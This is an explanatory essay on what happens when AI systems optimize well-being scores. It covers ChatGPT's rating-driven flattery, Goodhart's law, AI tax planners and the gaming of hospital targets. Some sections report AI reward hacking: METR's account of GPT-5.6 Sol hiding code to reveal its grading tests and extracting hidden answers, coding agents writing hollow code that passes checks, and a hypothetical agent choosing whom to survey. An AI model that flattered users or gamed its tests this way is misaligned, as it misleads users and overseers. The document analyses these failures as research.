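None of these cases shows that a platform improved people's lives. The better outcomes are slightly milder feelings towards the other party and, according to a video site's owner, users who say they are more satisfied. The harm is easier to see in the content Facebook promoted and in ChatGPT's replies than in anyone's well-being. Both companies have researched their users' well-being, but their public accounts of these two changes give no figures for it.

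Still, the cases differ in what the software counted. Facebook's points treated every comment as good, whatever it said. YouTube's stars and ChatGPT's thumbs at least record whether people thought the video or reply was good. But a video is finished before anyone rates it, whereas ChatGPT writes each reply for the person who will judge it and can learn to please that person directly. Asking people for their opinion therefore isn't enough if the software can influence that opinion. Flattery would have less effect on their answers to questions about last month's conversations, or about the decisions they made afterward.

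The other difference is whether anything besides the target could stop a change. YouTube refused to recommend certain videos even though this reduced watch time at first. OpenAI's testers had doubts but could not block the launch. Facebook's researchers had evidence but needed approval from managers who were worried about losing interactions. OpenAI reversed course within days because anyone could see the flattery in a single reply and post a screenshot. Facebook's problem was visible mainly in statistics that only Facebook had, and the company took more than two years to stop rewarding angry reactions.

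After the episode, OpenAI said that problems with a model's behaviour would be grounds to block a launch, even when the ratings are good. Flattery can therefore stop a launch, but the model is still trained partly to maximize users' ratings.

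## Could an AI system choose policies that raise well-being?

Users rate a chatbot's reply within seconds, whereas surveys of life satisfaction often produce one figure a year. An AI system that chose taxes or training schemes by their effect on that figure would learn very slowly. Detecting a gain of 0.05 points also takes 25,000 people per group, so comparing twenty versions of a scheme would require half a million people and, with yearly surveys, a year for each round. Researchers have therefore looked for data that arrive faster.

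### Estimates between surveys

Algan, Murtin and colleagues (2019), in *Well being through the lens of the internet*, sorted Google search terms into groups and weighted the groups so that the total followed Gallup's weekly measures of Americans' well-being. The formula also tracked most of those measures in data it had not been fitted to. *Nowcasting subjective well‑being with Google Trends*, an OECD working paper, extended the idea to 38 countries between 2010 and 2020. Its one-year-ahead predictions accounted for 83 percent of the variation in average well-being ($R^2$ = 0.83).

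A forecast that repeated each country's last figure would also account for much of the variation, because Finland scores above Greece every year. To choose policies, though, a program needs to detect changes of a few hundredths of a point within one country.

Social media data gives finer detail. *Robust language-based mental health assessments in time and space through social media* used about a billion tweets from 2 million Americans to estimate depression and anxiety for each county and week. *A year of pandemic* (Sarracino, Greyling and colleagues, 2023) calculated a daily happiness score for ten countries from the emotional tone of tweets. The score fell sharply when the pandemic and lockdowns began, recovered quickly, and then declined gradually in Europe for much of 2020. The paper calls the score Gross National Happiness, but it is unrelated to Bhutan's index.

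Weekly well-being estimates for each county would help a ministry that introduced a scheme county by county in random order, because it could compare early and late counties within months. But tweets reflect the mood of people who tweet, not their life satisfaction, and someone has to keep checking the estimates against surveys in case people start using the internet differently.

### How much a model can predict about one person

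To decide who should get what, a program needs predictions for individuals. In *Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing*, Oparina, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) tested how accurate these predictions can be, using surveys of more than a million people in Germany, Britain and the United States. They trained several algorithms on 80 percent of the respondents and tested them on the rest.

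The best algorithm explained 13 to 14 percent of the variation in people's well-being scores when it used the facts that researchers normally use, such as age, income, health, work and family. It explained 24 to 32 percent when it used almost everything the surveys asked, around 450 variables in the German and British data. Oparina and colleagues put the feasible maximum at about 30 percent. Some of the remaining variation is noise that no model could predict, because people's answers vary from one interview to the next. Allowing for that noise, the models capture about half of what is predictable in principle.

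*Identifying the top predictors of student well-being across cultures using machine learning* reports a similar figure, with 37 predictors explaining 33.6 percent of the variation in students' well-being. The best five alone explained 31.2 percent, so adding more facts about each person soon helps very little.

If scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, a model that explains 30 percent of the variation still has a typical error of about 1.7 points, compared with 2 points for guessing the national average for everyone. Such a model can describe groups, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether a particular applicant is struggling.

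### Why a good prediction can recommend a bad policy

The strongest predictors of well-being in Oparina and colleagues' data concern health, relationships, money and personality. In the British survey, worrying a great deal was among the top three. A government can't do much about its citizens' personalities, so a variable can predict well-being and still be useless to a planner. Oparina and colleagues describe their analysis as correlational and say the next step is to look for causes.

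A program that mistook correlation for causation could do harm. Suppose counselling raises the life satisfaction of distressed people from 5.0 to 5.5 and has no effect on others, who average 7.5. Four in five clients are distressed, compared with one in ten other people. Clients then average 5.9 and everybody else 7.25. A model that includes who has had counselling, but not who is distressed, will associate counselling with a score 1.35 points lower. A program that used this model to find the policy with the highest predicted average would close the service.

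A program could also mistake associations for effects in real data. The OECD's *The relationship between taxes, benefits and life satisfaction* (2026) finds that, in European countries, people in the bottom half of the income distribution who receive more in net transfers are clearly more satisfied. In the richest fifth, paying net taxes is associated with only slightly lower satisfaction, or no difference. A program that treated these associations as effects would tax the rich more and pay the poor more. But the paper also finds that people in countries with a heavier tax burden are less satisfied on average, at least where government is ineffective, and a program that treated this as an effect would cut taxes. More redistribution may well raise life satisfaction, but associations can't show by how much, because people who receive transfers differ from those who don't in other ways. Many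 are pensioners, for example, rather than workers.

In *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, Rosenfeld and Xu (2026) look at the same gap between predicting and helping. Their example is a school that offers extra help before a final exam and trains a model on earlier participants to choose whom to admit. Some of the chosen students won't come, and others will learn to look like good candidates. The model also doesn't account for how much passing matters to each student.

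Another problem is that a model that predicts who will pass after getting help may not identify who would benefit most from it. Suppose one student has a 95 percent chance of passing with help and 90 percent without it, while another has 60 percent with help and 30 percent without. The model would select the first student, although help would raise that student's chance by 5 percentage points and the second student's by 30.

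Rosenfeld and Xu want developers to write down a social welfare function instead:

$$\text{welfare} = \text{average of } w(x) \times u(x),$$

where $u(x)$ is the benefit to person $x$ of the program's decisions and $w(x)$ is the weight that a policymaker gives to that person. They argue that developers who maximize accuracy have already chosen such a function without noticing. It assumes that people benefit only from correct predictions, that everyone benefits equally, and that everyone has the same weight. Writing the formula out at least shows who has to choose $w$. It doesn't supply $u$, and for well-being $u$ is the hard part.

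### Asking simulated people

A researcher can easily use a language model to guess $u$ by describing a person, asking how satisfied that person would be, then changing the description and asking again.

Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, compared language models' guesses about people's life satisfaction with the answers of 64,000 people in 64 countries. Four models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, while ordinary regression trained on part of the same survey was off by 1.37. The language models were least accurate for the least satisfied people, whom a government would most want to find.

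The models also gave too much weight to education, unemployment and poor health, and too little to income and people's sense of freedom. They predicted that satisfaction rises with income almost equally steeply everywhere, although it rises much more steeply in poorer countries. After adjusting for individual circumstances, countries actually ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 above, but the models placed almost all of them within half a point of it. A planner who relied on these simulated citizens would spend too much on schooling and too little on cash payments, especially in poor countries.

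Pataranutaporn and colleagues suspected that the models were responding more to the wording of a description than to its meaning. They gave the models fabricated research papers about imaginary experiences, such as hearing unicorn voices or having a dinosaur companion, that linked one experience to high life satisfaction and another to low. They then asked about experiences worded to fall somewhere in between. In three of the four models, the predictions shifted gradually from one extreme to the other as the wording changed, although the papers contained no information about the cases in the middle. A model might therefore rate a new policy highly because its description resembles that of a popular one.

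Newer models share some of these faults. Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, had six models released since then predict the answers of 93,901 people in 66 countries. Within income groups, the standard deviation averaged 2.17 points for real scores and between 0.86 and 1.64 for the models' predictions, which is 24 to 60 percent lower. The predictions did broadly match the real pattern of more variation among poor people than among richer ones.

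Much of this narrowing comes from the task, because the instructions asked for each person's most likely answer, which is rarely an extreme one. Regressions trained on the survey also narrowed the spread. For policy, the narrowing matters most at the low end of the scale. Suppose scores in an income group follow a bell curve around 7. About one person in eight would be at 4 or below with the real spread, but fewer than one in 300 would be with Claude Sonnet 5's average spread of 0.90. A rule that limited the share of people at 4 or below would then appear to be met almost everywhere.

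In a test resembling a policy experiment, Powdthavee also assigned each of 2,000 respondents all ten positions on the income ladder in turn, leaving the rest of their profiles unchanged. Claude Sonnet 5 raised its prediction by 0.154 points for each step up. But the ladder shows a household's place in its own country, so no policy can move everyone up a step, and the test did not check whether real people who got richer would answer the same way. Powdthavee warns that such data may estimate the gains from an intervention poorly.

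### Planners in simulated economies

In 2022 Stephan Zheng and colleagues published the AI Economist, a program trained to set tax policy in an artificial society. Simulated workers gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses, and each learned by trial and error to earn more while working less. The program set the tax rate for each of seven income brackets, shared out the revenue equally, and learned from the results.

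The planner's objective was productivity multiplied by equality, where equality is 1 if everyone has the same income. An economy that produces 90 with an equality of 0.7 scores 63, while one that produces 100 with an equality of 0.6 scores 60. In the 2020 version of the work, the planner's taxes scored 16 percent higher on this objective than taxes set by a standard formula from the economist Emmanuel Saez, even though some workers learned to shift income between periods to avoid tax.

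Raphael Koster and colleagues at DeepMind asked people to judge a rule designed by an AI system, in a project called Democratic AI, also published in 2022. Four players received unequal sums of money and decided how much to put into a common fund, which grew before a rule shared it out. The researchers trained a program on simulated players, modelled on human ones, to find the rule that would win the most votes. New human players then tried the program's rule and rules designed by people, and a majority preferred the program's. It paid players mainly according to the share of their own money they had contributed, so a poor player who gave everything did well. Players who gave less than about half of their money got almost nothing back.

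Votes by people who have lived under both rules are better evidence of $u$ than a formula the researchers wrote. However, a program optimized for majority support can gain it by treating the minority badly, and a few rounds of an online game for small sums are very different from a tax system.

*LLM Economist* (2025), by Seth Karten and colleagues, replaced the simple simulated workers with up to a hundred played by language models. These workers had backgrounds based on American census statistics and chose how much to work. Another language model proposed tax schedules that produced more total welfare than Saez's formula. The workers seem more lifelike than those of 2022, but Powdthavee's results suggest caution. If simulated people differ less from one another than real people do, a tax schedule tuned to them could go wrong for people in unusual situations. None of these three planners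 was trained to raise life satisfaction as surveys measure it.

### A theorem about AI governments

In *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024) ask what a planner would have to know before anyone could guarantee its decisions. They model society as a sequence of states, where the utility $u_i(s)$ measures how good state $s$ is for person $i$. A social welfare function combines these utilities and can represent the same range of attitudes to inequality as the isoelastic formula. When the planner takes an action, society moves to a new state with some probability, and a discount factor $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later states at each step.

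An AI agent is aligned, in their definition, if it always takes the actions that maximize expected welfare, added up over the future in this way. Nobody can achieve this exactly, so they define a weaker standard. Let $V^{\pi}(s)$ be the expected total when the agent follows policy $\pi$ from state $s$. The policy is "probably approximately aligned" if

$$V^{\pi}(s) \geq \max_{\pi'} V^{\pi'}(s) - \varepsilon$$

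holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. In words, the agent very probably comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible government.

The policy they construct uses a model of society to imagine what could follow each action. It asks a random sample of citizens to rate the imagined futures, repeats this for the decisions that would come next, and picks the action with the best total. They prove that this works if the model is accurate enough. The condition is

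$$D < \frac{\varepsilon^2 (1-\gamma)^6}{8\,(U_{\max}-U_{\min})^2},$$

where $D$ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), for the worst combination of state and action. $U_{\max}$ and $U_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible utilities.

Suppose utilities range from 0 to 10, the discount factor is 0.9, and the tolerance is 5, which equals losing half a point of average utility in every period. Then $D$ must be below about 0.00000003. If an action has a 50 percent chance of causing a recession, the model's estimate must be between 49.9875 and 50.0125 percent. The model must be this accurate about every action in every situation, and no economic model comes close to that.

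With a perfect model of society, ten possible actions and a 5 percent risk of failure, Berdoz and Wattenhofer's formulas require the planner to look 71 steps ahead and imagine nearly 4 billion futures per action at each step. In a country of 60 million, about 59.5 million people would have to rate these futures. These numbers come from a worst-case proof, and a cleverer method might need far fewer. Berdoz and Wattenhofer accept that their policy is too demanding for small tolerances, and doubt that governments could use such policies as a primary tool for decisions.

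The proof also assumes that people can judge a whole future society, whereas respondents to a life satisfaction survey rate only their own lives today. It assumes that people's preferences never change and that society's membership is fixed, with no births or deaths.

**Safe policies.** Berdoz and Wattenhofer's second result is more modest and more useful. They call a policy safe if, with high probability, it never takes an action after which even the best government could not reach a minimum level of welfare. Any policy, including one whose workings nobody understands, can be made safe by adding a separate check that estimates the value of each action and forbids those that don't exceed the minimum by a margin. The less accurate the model of society, the wider the margin has to be.

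This uses welfare as a limit, which requires much less knowledge. Suppose the minimum is an average utility of 5 in every period and the check estimates that an action would lead to an average of 7. With the same scale and discount factor, and ignoring sampling errors, the check can approve the action if the model's error on the 50 percent recession risk is at most 0.75 percentage points. That is 60 times looser than before, but it still requires more accuracy than most economic forecasts achieve. As the model gets worse, the check forbids more actions until the program can do nothing. An approved action is also "safe" only in the sense that a good government could still rescue the situation, not that this program would.

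### If the planner were far more capable

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider AI that outperforms people at every economically valuable task and takes over the main decisions. In their best scenario, its goals match human flourishing perfectly, and it maximizes people's long-run utility in a fully automated economy. They treat this as a baseline for judging worse outcomes and explain why it would be hard to achieve. One reason they give is that people don't know their own goals exactly and pursue imperfect proxies, such as GDP per head and reported life satisfaction.

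They then ask how much risk of extinction a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster growth. With realistic assumptions, the planner would give up a great deal to reduce the risk and might prefer not to develop such AI at all. This reverses only if utility can grow without limit, which life satisfaction can't do because its scale stops at 10. Even so, a planner that maximized expected average life satisfaction, counting extinction as 0, would take alarming risks. For a society averaging 7.5, the planner would accept almost a 25 percent chance of extinction if survival guaranteed everyone a 10.

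### What governments let software decide

Governments use AI for much narrower jobs than choosing policies. According to the OECD, they commonly use it in social programmes to answer clients' questions, automate back-office work and detect fraud, and are proceeding with caution. A fraud detector is built to find false claims. It can leave honest claimants worse off if it delays their payments, and its objective would not measure that loss.

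Some AI systems influence who gets help. Austria's employment service developed a model that sorted job seekers into three groups by their predicted chance of finding work, and planned to concentrate expensive support on the middle group. The data protection authority blocked the planned launch in 2020. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named a virtual assistant called Diella minister for public procurement, with the stated aim of ending corruption in government contracts. Neither system was designed to target well-being directly.

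No government appears to have publicly adopted life satisfaction, WELLBYs or a national well-being index as the objective of an AI system. The French employment service's welfare score comes closest, but it was based on job applications rather than surveys. The service's system also only suggested jobs, so people could ignore a bad recommendation, which they could not do with a tax rate chosen the same way.

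## Why does an indicator fail once it is optimized?

If a ministry made average life satisfaction the objective of its software, the software would favor whatever raised the reported average, whether or not it improved anyone's life. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, warned that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Most people quote a later version, popularized by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern's wording is more absolute. Goodhart wrote only that the link between a measure and what it stands for tends to break, which leaves open how far it breaks and whether optimizing the measure still does some good.

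### Four ways the link breaks

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. A score combines a true value and an error, so picking the highest score also favours large positive errors. The town that ranks first for happiness is probably happy, but its sample probably also overstated how happy it is.

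In extremal Goodhart, optimization pushes an indicator beyond the range in which anyone has observed its relationship to well-being. Suppose surveys find that people with three free hours a day are more satisfied than people with one. A program that extrapolated this trend would aim for sixteen free hours, which usually means having no job, and unemployed people rate their lives well below average.

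Causal Goodhart happens when an intervention changes the measure but not the goal. Club members may be more satisfied because they are healthy enough to go out, in which case enrolling everybody in a club wouldn't make anyone healthier. In the crudest form, the intervention changes the measure directly. Americans' ratings of their lives rose by about 0.6 points when Gallup stopped asking about politics first, though their lives had not improved. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a similar problem with chatbots. If informative answers tend to be long, a model that grades answers may learn to reward length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better.

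Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own goals, such as the publishers who turned to outrage after Facebook began rewarding comments in 2018. If a government paid mayors according to their residents' average satisfaction, a mayor could earn more by driving unhappy people out of town.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that this classification's adversarial category is too broad and that its regressional category doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection has some force. When a town tops a ranking partly by luck, it is less happy than its score suggests, but the scores are as informative as before, so a statistician can calculate the size of this gap in advance.

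### How much of the winner's score is real

Suppose a ministry has 1,000 candidate policies and a rough estimate of how much each would raise life satisfaction. The true benefits follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and so do the errors in the estimates, independently of the benefits. The estimates then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest estimate is about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6. Since benefits and errors vary equally, each contributes half of this on average, so the true benefit of that policy is about 2.3.

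If one unit is a tenth of a point of life satisfaction, the ministry expects a gain of 0.46 points and gets 0.23. A cost-benefit analysis in WELLBYs would value the policy at twice its worth. The ministry still does better than if it had picked a policy at random, which would have produced no gain on average, and even the best of the 1,000 policies would have produced only 3.2 units. Searching through a million policies would raise the real gain to about 3.4 units, but the ministry would overestimate that gain by the same amount.

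*Photons = Tokens* (2026) describes the general pattern of such errors. The winner's score grows roughly with $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$, where $N$ is the number of candidates, while the share of the score that is real stays the same. The paper concludes that stronger optimization doesn't help, but its formula doesn't support this, since a fixed share of a growing score also grows.

An analyst who knows how noisy the estimates are can correct for this. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls regressional Goodhart the easiest form to beat, using Bayes' rule. In the example, the correction halves every score and so leaves their order unchanged, but the order can change when the evidence varies in quality. A policy that scores 4 in a weak study, with an error standard deviation of 2, has an expected benefit of 4 × 1/(1 + 4) = 0.8. One that scores 2 in a good study, with an error standard deviation of 0.5, has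 an expected benefit of 2 × 1/(1 + 0.25) = 1.6.

Using the score as a limit leads to less overrating than using it to pick a winner. If the ministry only rejects the 10 percent of policies with the lowest scores, the remaining policies are overrated by 0.14 on average, compared with 2.3 for the highest-scoring policy. This advantage shrinks if a program maximizes something else, such as savings, and searches for policies that barely pass the limit.

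### When some errors are huge

If an indicator's errors follow a bell curve, very large errors are practically impossible. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome of optimizing an indicator depends on how often such errors occur. Suppose that one evaluation in a hundred also contains a serious fault, such as a data-entry mistake, which adds between 10 and 1,000 to the score regardless of how good the policy is.

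| Candidate policies | Winner's true benefit with ordinary errors | Winner's true benefit with occasional faults |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.0 |

With ten candidate policies, there is a 90 percent chance that no evaluation contains a fault. With 1,000, about ten evaluations do, and the winner is the policy whose evaluation has the largest fault. On average, that policy is no better than one picked at random, so the longer search loses the gain that a short one would have achieved.

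El-Mhamdi and Hoang find the same rise and fall when the true benefit has an upper limit and the errors follow a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in size makes errors rarer by the same factor. They suggest that with such errors, a measure that correlates at 0.9 with the goal is only good for discarding roughly the worst half of the candidates, and that safely picking the top 1 percent would require a correlation of 0.99995.

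An error in average life satisfaction can't exceed 10 points, because the scale runs from 0 to 10. But a program that ranks policies by WELLBYs per pound can make much larger errors, because it also multiplies by the duration and divides by the cost. Errors that multiply are much more likely to produce extreme results than errors that add up. For example, if a cost is missing a zero, the policy looks ten times as cost-effective as it is.

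A search can also leave people worse off than no search if bad policies get the largest errors. Suppose one policy in a hundred punishes critics of the government. Such a policy makes people's lives worse by 5 units, but frightened respondents give such high ratings that it scores 15. A program comparing 1,000 policies would almost certainly choose one of these policies. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that, in an extreme case where the worst outcomes attract the largest errors, the expected loss grows without limit as selection becomes stricter.

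That last result needed errors that depend on the benefit, but most of their proofs assume that the two are independent. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops this assumption in two cases. In the first, benefits and errors follow bell curves, and dependence changes the size of the gain but doesn't eliminate it, provided benefits vary more than errors. In the example of 1,000 policies, where they vary equally, a correlation of −0.5 between benefit and error would cut the winner's benefit from 2.3 to 1.6. In the second case, large errors are common and the least beneficial policies tend to have the largest ones. Maximizing the score then pushes the benefit down to its minimum, whereas with independent errors it would only fall back to the average. The second case is a single constructed example, but it shows that a planner needs to know which policies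 get the large errors as well as how common large errors are.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender system whose users gradually come to want what they have been shown. The test used to choose among 100,000 versions assumed that this happens more slowly than it really does. Test scores correlated at 0.8 with users' true satisfaction, yet the version with the best score achieved less than 2 percent of the satisfaction possible with the most satisfying version. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard such a simple model as compelling evidence about real platforms.

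Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that we can't tell in advance where optimization will start to do harm, because we can't write down the true goal and so can't know how the errors behave. This is partly true for a ministry, which could repeat a survey with a new sample to catch a lucky result or a data-entry mistake. The repeat survey would still miss a policy that frightens people into giving better answers, because they would give the same answers again.

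### What an index leaves out

A perfectly accurate index can still fail if it omits something people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world where people value several things and the resources to provide them are limited. A program maximizes an objective that covers only some of these things. As long as some of an omitted good remains, the program can raise its score by reducing that good slightly and shifting the freed resources to something in the objective. If it ever settles on a final allocation, every omitted good is at its minimum.

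Suppose a ministry has an index of health, income and safety that leaves out privacy, which is also missing from the eleven topics of the OECD's original Better Life Index. The ministry divides 20 units of effort among health, income, safety and privacy. The value of each area is the logarithm of the effort it gets, so each added unit adds less value than the one before. The program starts with a lot of effort going to privacy.

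| Effort on privacy | Effort on each of the other three | Index | Index plus the value of privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 3 | 3.3 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.8 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 6 | 5.4 | 6.1 |
| 1 | 6.33 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 0.1 | 6.63 | 5.7 | 3.4 |
| 0.001 | 6.67 | 5.7 | −1.2 |

The index rises in every row, although it barely changes at the end. Total well-being improves at first, then falls below its starting point and keeps falling without limit as privacy approaches zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example is a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diverse content and community well-being, but include only the first two in the objective because the others are harder to measure. Users and designers gain at first and then lose, and the same happens whichever two of the four the objective includes.

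Answers to a life satisfaction question can reflect a loss of privacy even if nobody has listed privacy as part of well-being, because people who mind the loss can give a lower rating. But they can't lower their rating because of surveillance they haven't noticed.

The theorem requires that the goods compete for the same resources, that at least one omitted good can fall far enough to outweigh the gains, and that the program pursues a fixed objective as far as it can. A vaccination campaign that raises healthy life expectancy without using anyone's private data doesn't meet these conditions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that if the program must keep every omitted good at its current level, any gain in a suitable objective is a real gain. The difficulty is knowing what all the omitted goods are. Alternatively, people can keep revising the objective to cover what matters most to them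 at the time. That works if the program wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for them to react. If they learn about the effects from a yearly survey, the changes would have to be very slow.

Optimizing a proxy can still be useful. For the French employment service, ranking jobs by predicted applications came close to ranking them by welfare. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) similarly argues that not every proxy becomes harmful, but that each needs testing under the optimization pressure it will face in use.

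In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied the models that score chatbots' replies during training. They prove that if scoring errors are independent of quality and rarely large, training harder keeps improving the replies, but frequent huge errors can produce very high scores without improving them. Scores from the two models they examined mostly looked like bell curves, which is reassuring, but the researchers believe that errors and quality are not independent in practice.

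### AI systems that exploit their measures

An AI system is reward hacking when it raises its score without doing what its designers wanted. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) observes that most known examples are harmless and that developers can usually fix them by changing the objective. It also proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes will cause a catastrophe, while a system with limited abilities can produce good results from the same objective. The proof concerns systems far more capable than today's, but current systems already exploit the tests developers use to measure them.

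The research group METR estimates the length of the software tasks that an AI model can complete half the time, measured by how long people need to do them. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. On one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it, and on another it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR could score these attempts in three ways.

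| Treatment of cheating | Estimated task length | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR considers none of these figures robust. It adds that the wording of prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate depends on more than the model's own tendencies. METR also judged from other evidence that the model was not far more capable than its rivals, which suggests the highest figure mostly measures cheating.

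Other coding agents do similar things. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes a collection that includes 2,243 runs in which agents wrote hollow code that satisfied the automatic check. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) excluded adversarial effects from its findings because models were then too weak to manipulate their scores, but it warned that stronger ones might.

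A coding agent can cheat because it has access to the tests that grade it. A program that only ranks vacancies has no such access to the survey that job seekers answer six months later. But if an employment service let an AI agent run the whole process, including sending out the survey, the agent could raise the average score by choosing whom to ask and when, without finding anyone a better job.

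## How can well-being scores be gamed, and what prevents it?

People have long gamed scores without AI by choosing whom to measure and when. The best-documented cases come from hospital targets and country rankings, because few governments have ever judged anyone by a well-being score.

### Hospital waiting times

From 2001 the English health service rated its trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals and ambulances, from zero to three stars each year. The rating combined about 50 kinds of target and emphasized a few. Managers of trusts with poor ratings risked public shaming and dismissal. Bevan and Hood (2006) call this regime "targets and terror" in *What's Measured Is What Matters*.

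Reported performance improved quickly. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23 percent in 2002 to 5.3 percent by the spring of 2004. In March 2003, almost nobody on England's waiting list for planned hospital admission had waited more than a year. In the countries without star ratings, the share was 10 percent in Scotland, 16 percent in Wales and 22 percent in Northern Ireland. Some of the improvement was real. According to the Office of Health Economics' *You Don't Always Get What You Want*, Carol Propper and her co-authors compared England with Scotland and found that the policy did shorten waits.

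Some of it was not.

| Target | How some trusts met it | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Reach life-threatening emergencies within 8 minutes | Recorded slightly late arrivals as on time | A third of ambulance trusts |
| Deal with emergency patients within four hours | Drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations during the measured period | Widespread, according to doctors' surveys |
| Give emergency admissions a bed within 12 hours | Put trolleys in hallways and called them beds | Reported by inspectors, no count |
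| Keep waits for appointments and operations below a maximum | Altered waiting list records | Nine trusts and nearly 6,000 records; in later spot checks, deliberate misreporting at 3 of 41 trusts |

One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Over two years, 25 patients lost their vision as a result, and that number is probably an underestimate.

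According to official figures for 2004/05, 96 percent of emergency patients got through within four hours, but only 77 percent of patients in an independent survey reported doing so. Some patients may have misremembered. Bevan and Hood can't say how much of the improvement was genuine, because nobody systematically audited the data. The studies they cite found gaming at between 7 and 33 percent of trusts, so most trusts apparently either did not cheat or were not caught.

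### The Doing Business rankings

The World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. China ranked 78th in the 2017 edition, and the draft of the next one put it 85th. Chinese officials had complained about their ranking, and the Bank was negotiating a capital increase with its member countries, including China.

The Bank later hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) reports that aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, told staff to calculate China's position with Hong Kong's data included, which put it 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, ruled this out for political reasons. Staff also considered counting only the better-scoring of Beijing and Shanghai, but the same rule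 would have raised the scores of China's rivals too. Finally, they looked for questionable data points that they could change with little effect on other results, and changed three, including the credit China received for a law on secured lending. China's score rose by nearly one point, enough to return it to 78th place.

The investigators found no evidence that Kim directly ordered illegitimate changes. Georgieva, by then head of the International Monetary Fund, disagreed "fundamentally with the findings and interpretations" about her role, in a statement quoted in *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings*.

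No single change to the data was absurd, so the manipulation was hard to see from outside. The World Bank also had a conflict of interest, because it sold advice to governments that wanted to climb the rankings in its Doing Business report. In the 2020 edition, staff altered data so that Saudi Arabia, which had bought a good deal of this advice, would overtake Jordan as the most improved country. The Bank announced the end of the report on 16 September 2021, the day after the date on the investigators' findings (World Bank, 2021).

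### Why a happiness target invites manipulation

The economists Frey and Stutzer (2008), in *Should National Happiness Be Maximized?*, expect the same to happen to any happiness index that becomes a government's goal. In their model, a government chooses its policies to maximize

$$G = G(H, P, I) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V \geq V',$$

where $H$ is the population's happiness, $P$ the private benefits of holding power, $I$ the ruling party's ideological aims, $V$ its votes and $V'$ the votes it needs for re-election. A government that is sure of winning can pursue $P$ and $I$. One that might lose pursues votes, and happiness matters to it only as far as it brings votes. If voters judge the government by a published index, a higher figure wins votes whether or not anyone is happier, and changing a figure is often cheaper than improving lives.

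Frey and Stutzer note that governments have manipulated other statistics. Some removed the long-term unemployed from the official workforce, which lowered the unemployment rate. Several countries, most notably Greece and Italy, used accounting tricks to meet the requirement for joining the euro that deficits stay below 3 percent of GDP. A government that couldn't alter an indicator could promote a different one that made it look better. Frey (2012), in *Happiness and Public Policies*, a paper for an expert group appointed by Bhutan's king, adds that surveys are especially easy to manipulate. Officials could reorder the questions, discard very low answers as not serious, or invent high ones, and outsiders would hardly notice.

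Citizens would also have a reason to distort the figure. Once happiness is the official goal, a left-wing voter under a right-wing government can express disapproval by understating their happiness. The voter risks nothing, because nobody else can observe how happy they are. Suppose the government's supporters add a point to their life satisfaction and its opponents subtract one. If support falls from 45 to 35 percent and opposition rises from 35 to 45 percent, the average drops by 0.2 points even though nobody's life has changed. That is more than three times the drop Deaton's arithmetic predicted for the American recession.

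The argument about citizens is weaker than the one about governments. Neither paper gives data on people misreporting their happiness for political reasons, and one respondent can barely change a national average, so only people who enjoy registering a protest have much reason to do it. The argument about governments has plenty of evidence, but all of Frey's examples are economic statistics, such as Argentina's official inflation rate of 9.7 percent when the real one was about 24 percent. He also claims that such statistics are harder to distort than happiness scores. His examples show that governments falsify politically important figures, but not whether happiness figures would be distorted more. Stutzer (2019), in *Happiness and Public Policy*, still makes both objections to maximizing a happiness score. Neither he nor Frey objects to measuring happiness, and in 2008 both wanted national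 indicators to inform public debate.

### What an AI system that talks to people could add

Suppose an employment service runs a chatbot that advises job seekers and is rewarded for how they later score on life satisfaction. The chatbot could raise their scores in at least five ways without helping them.

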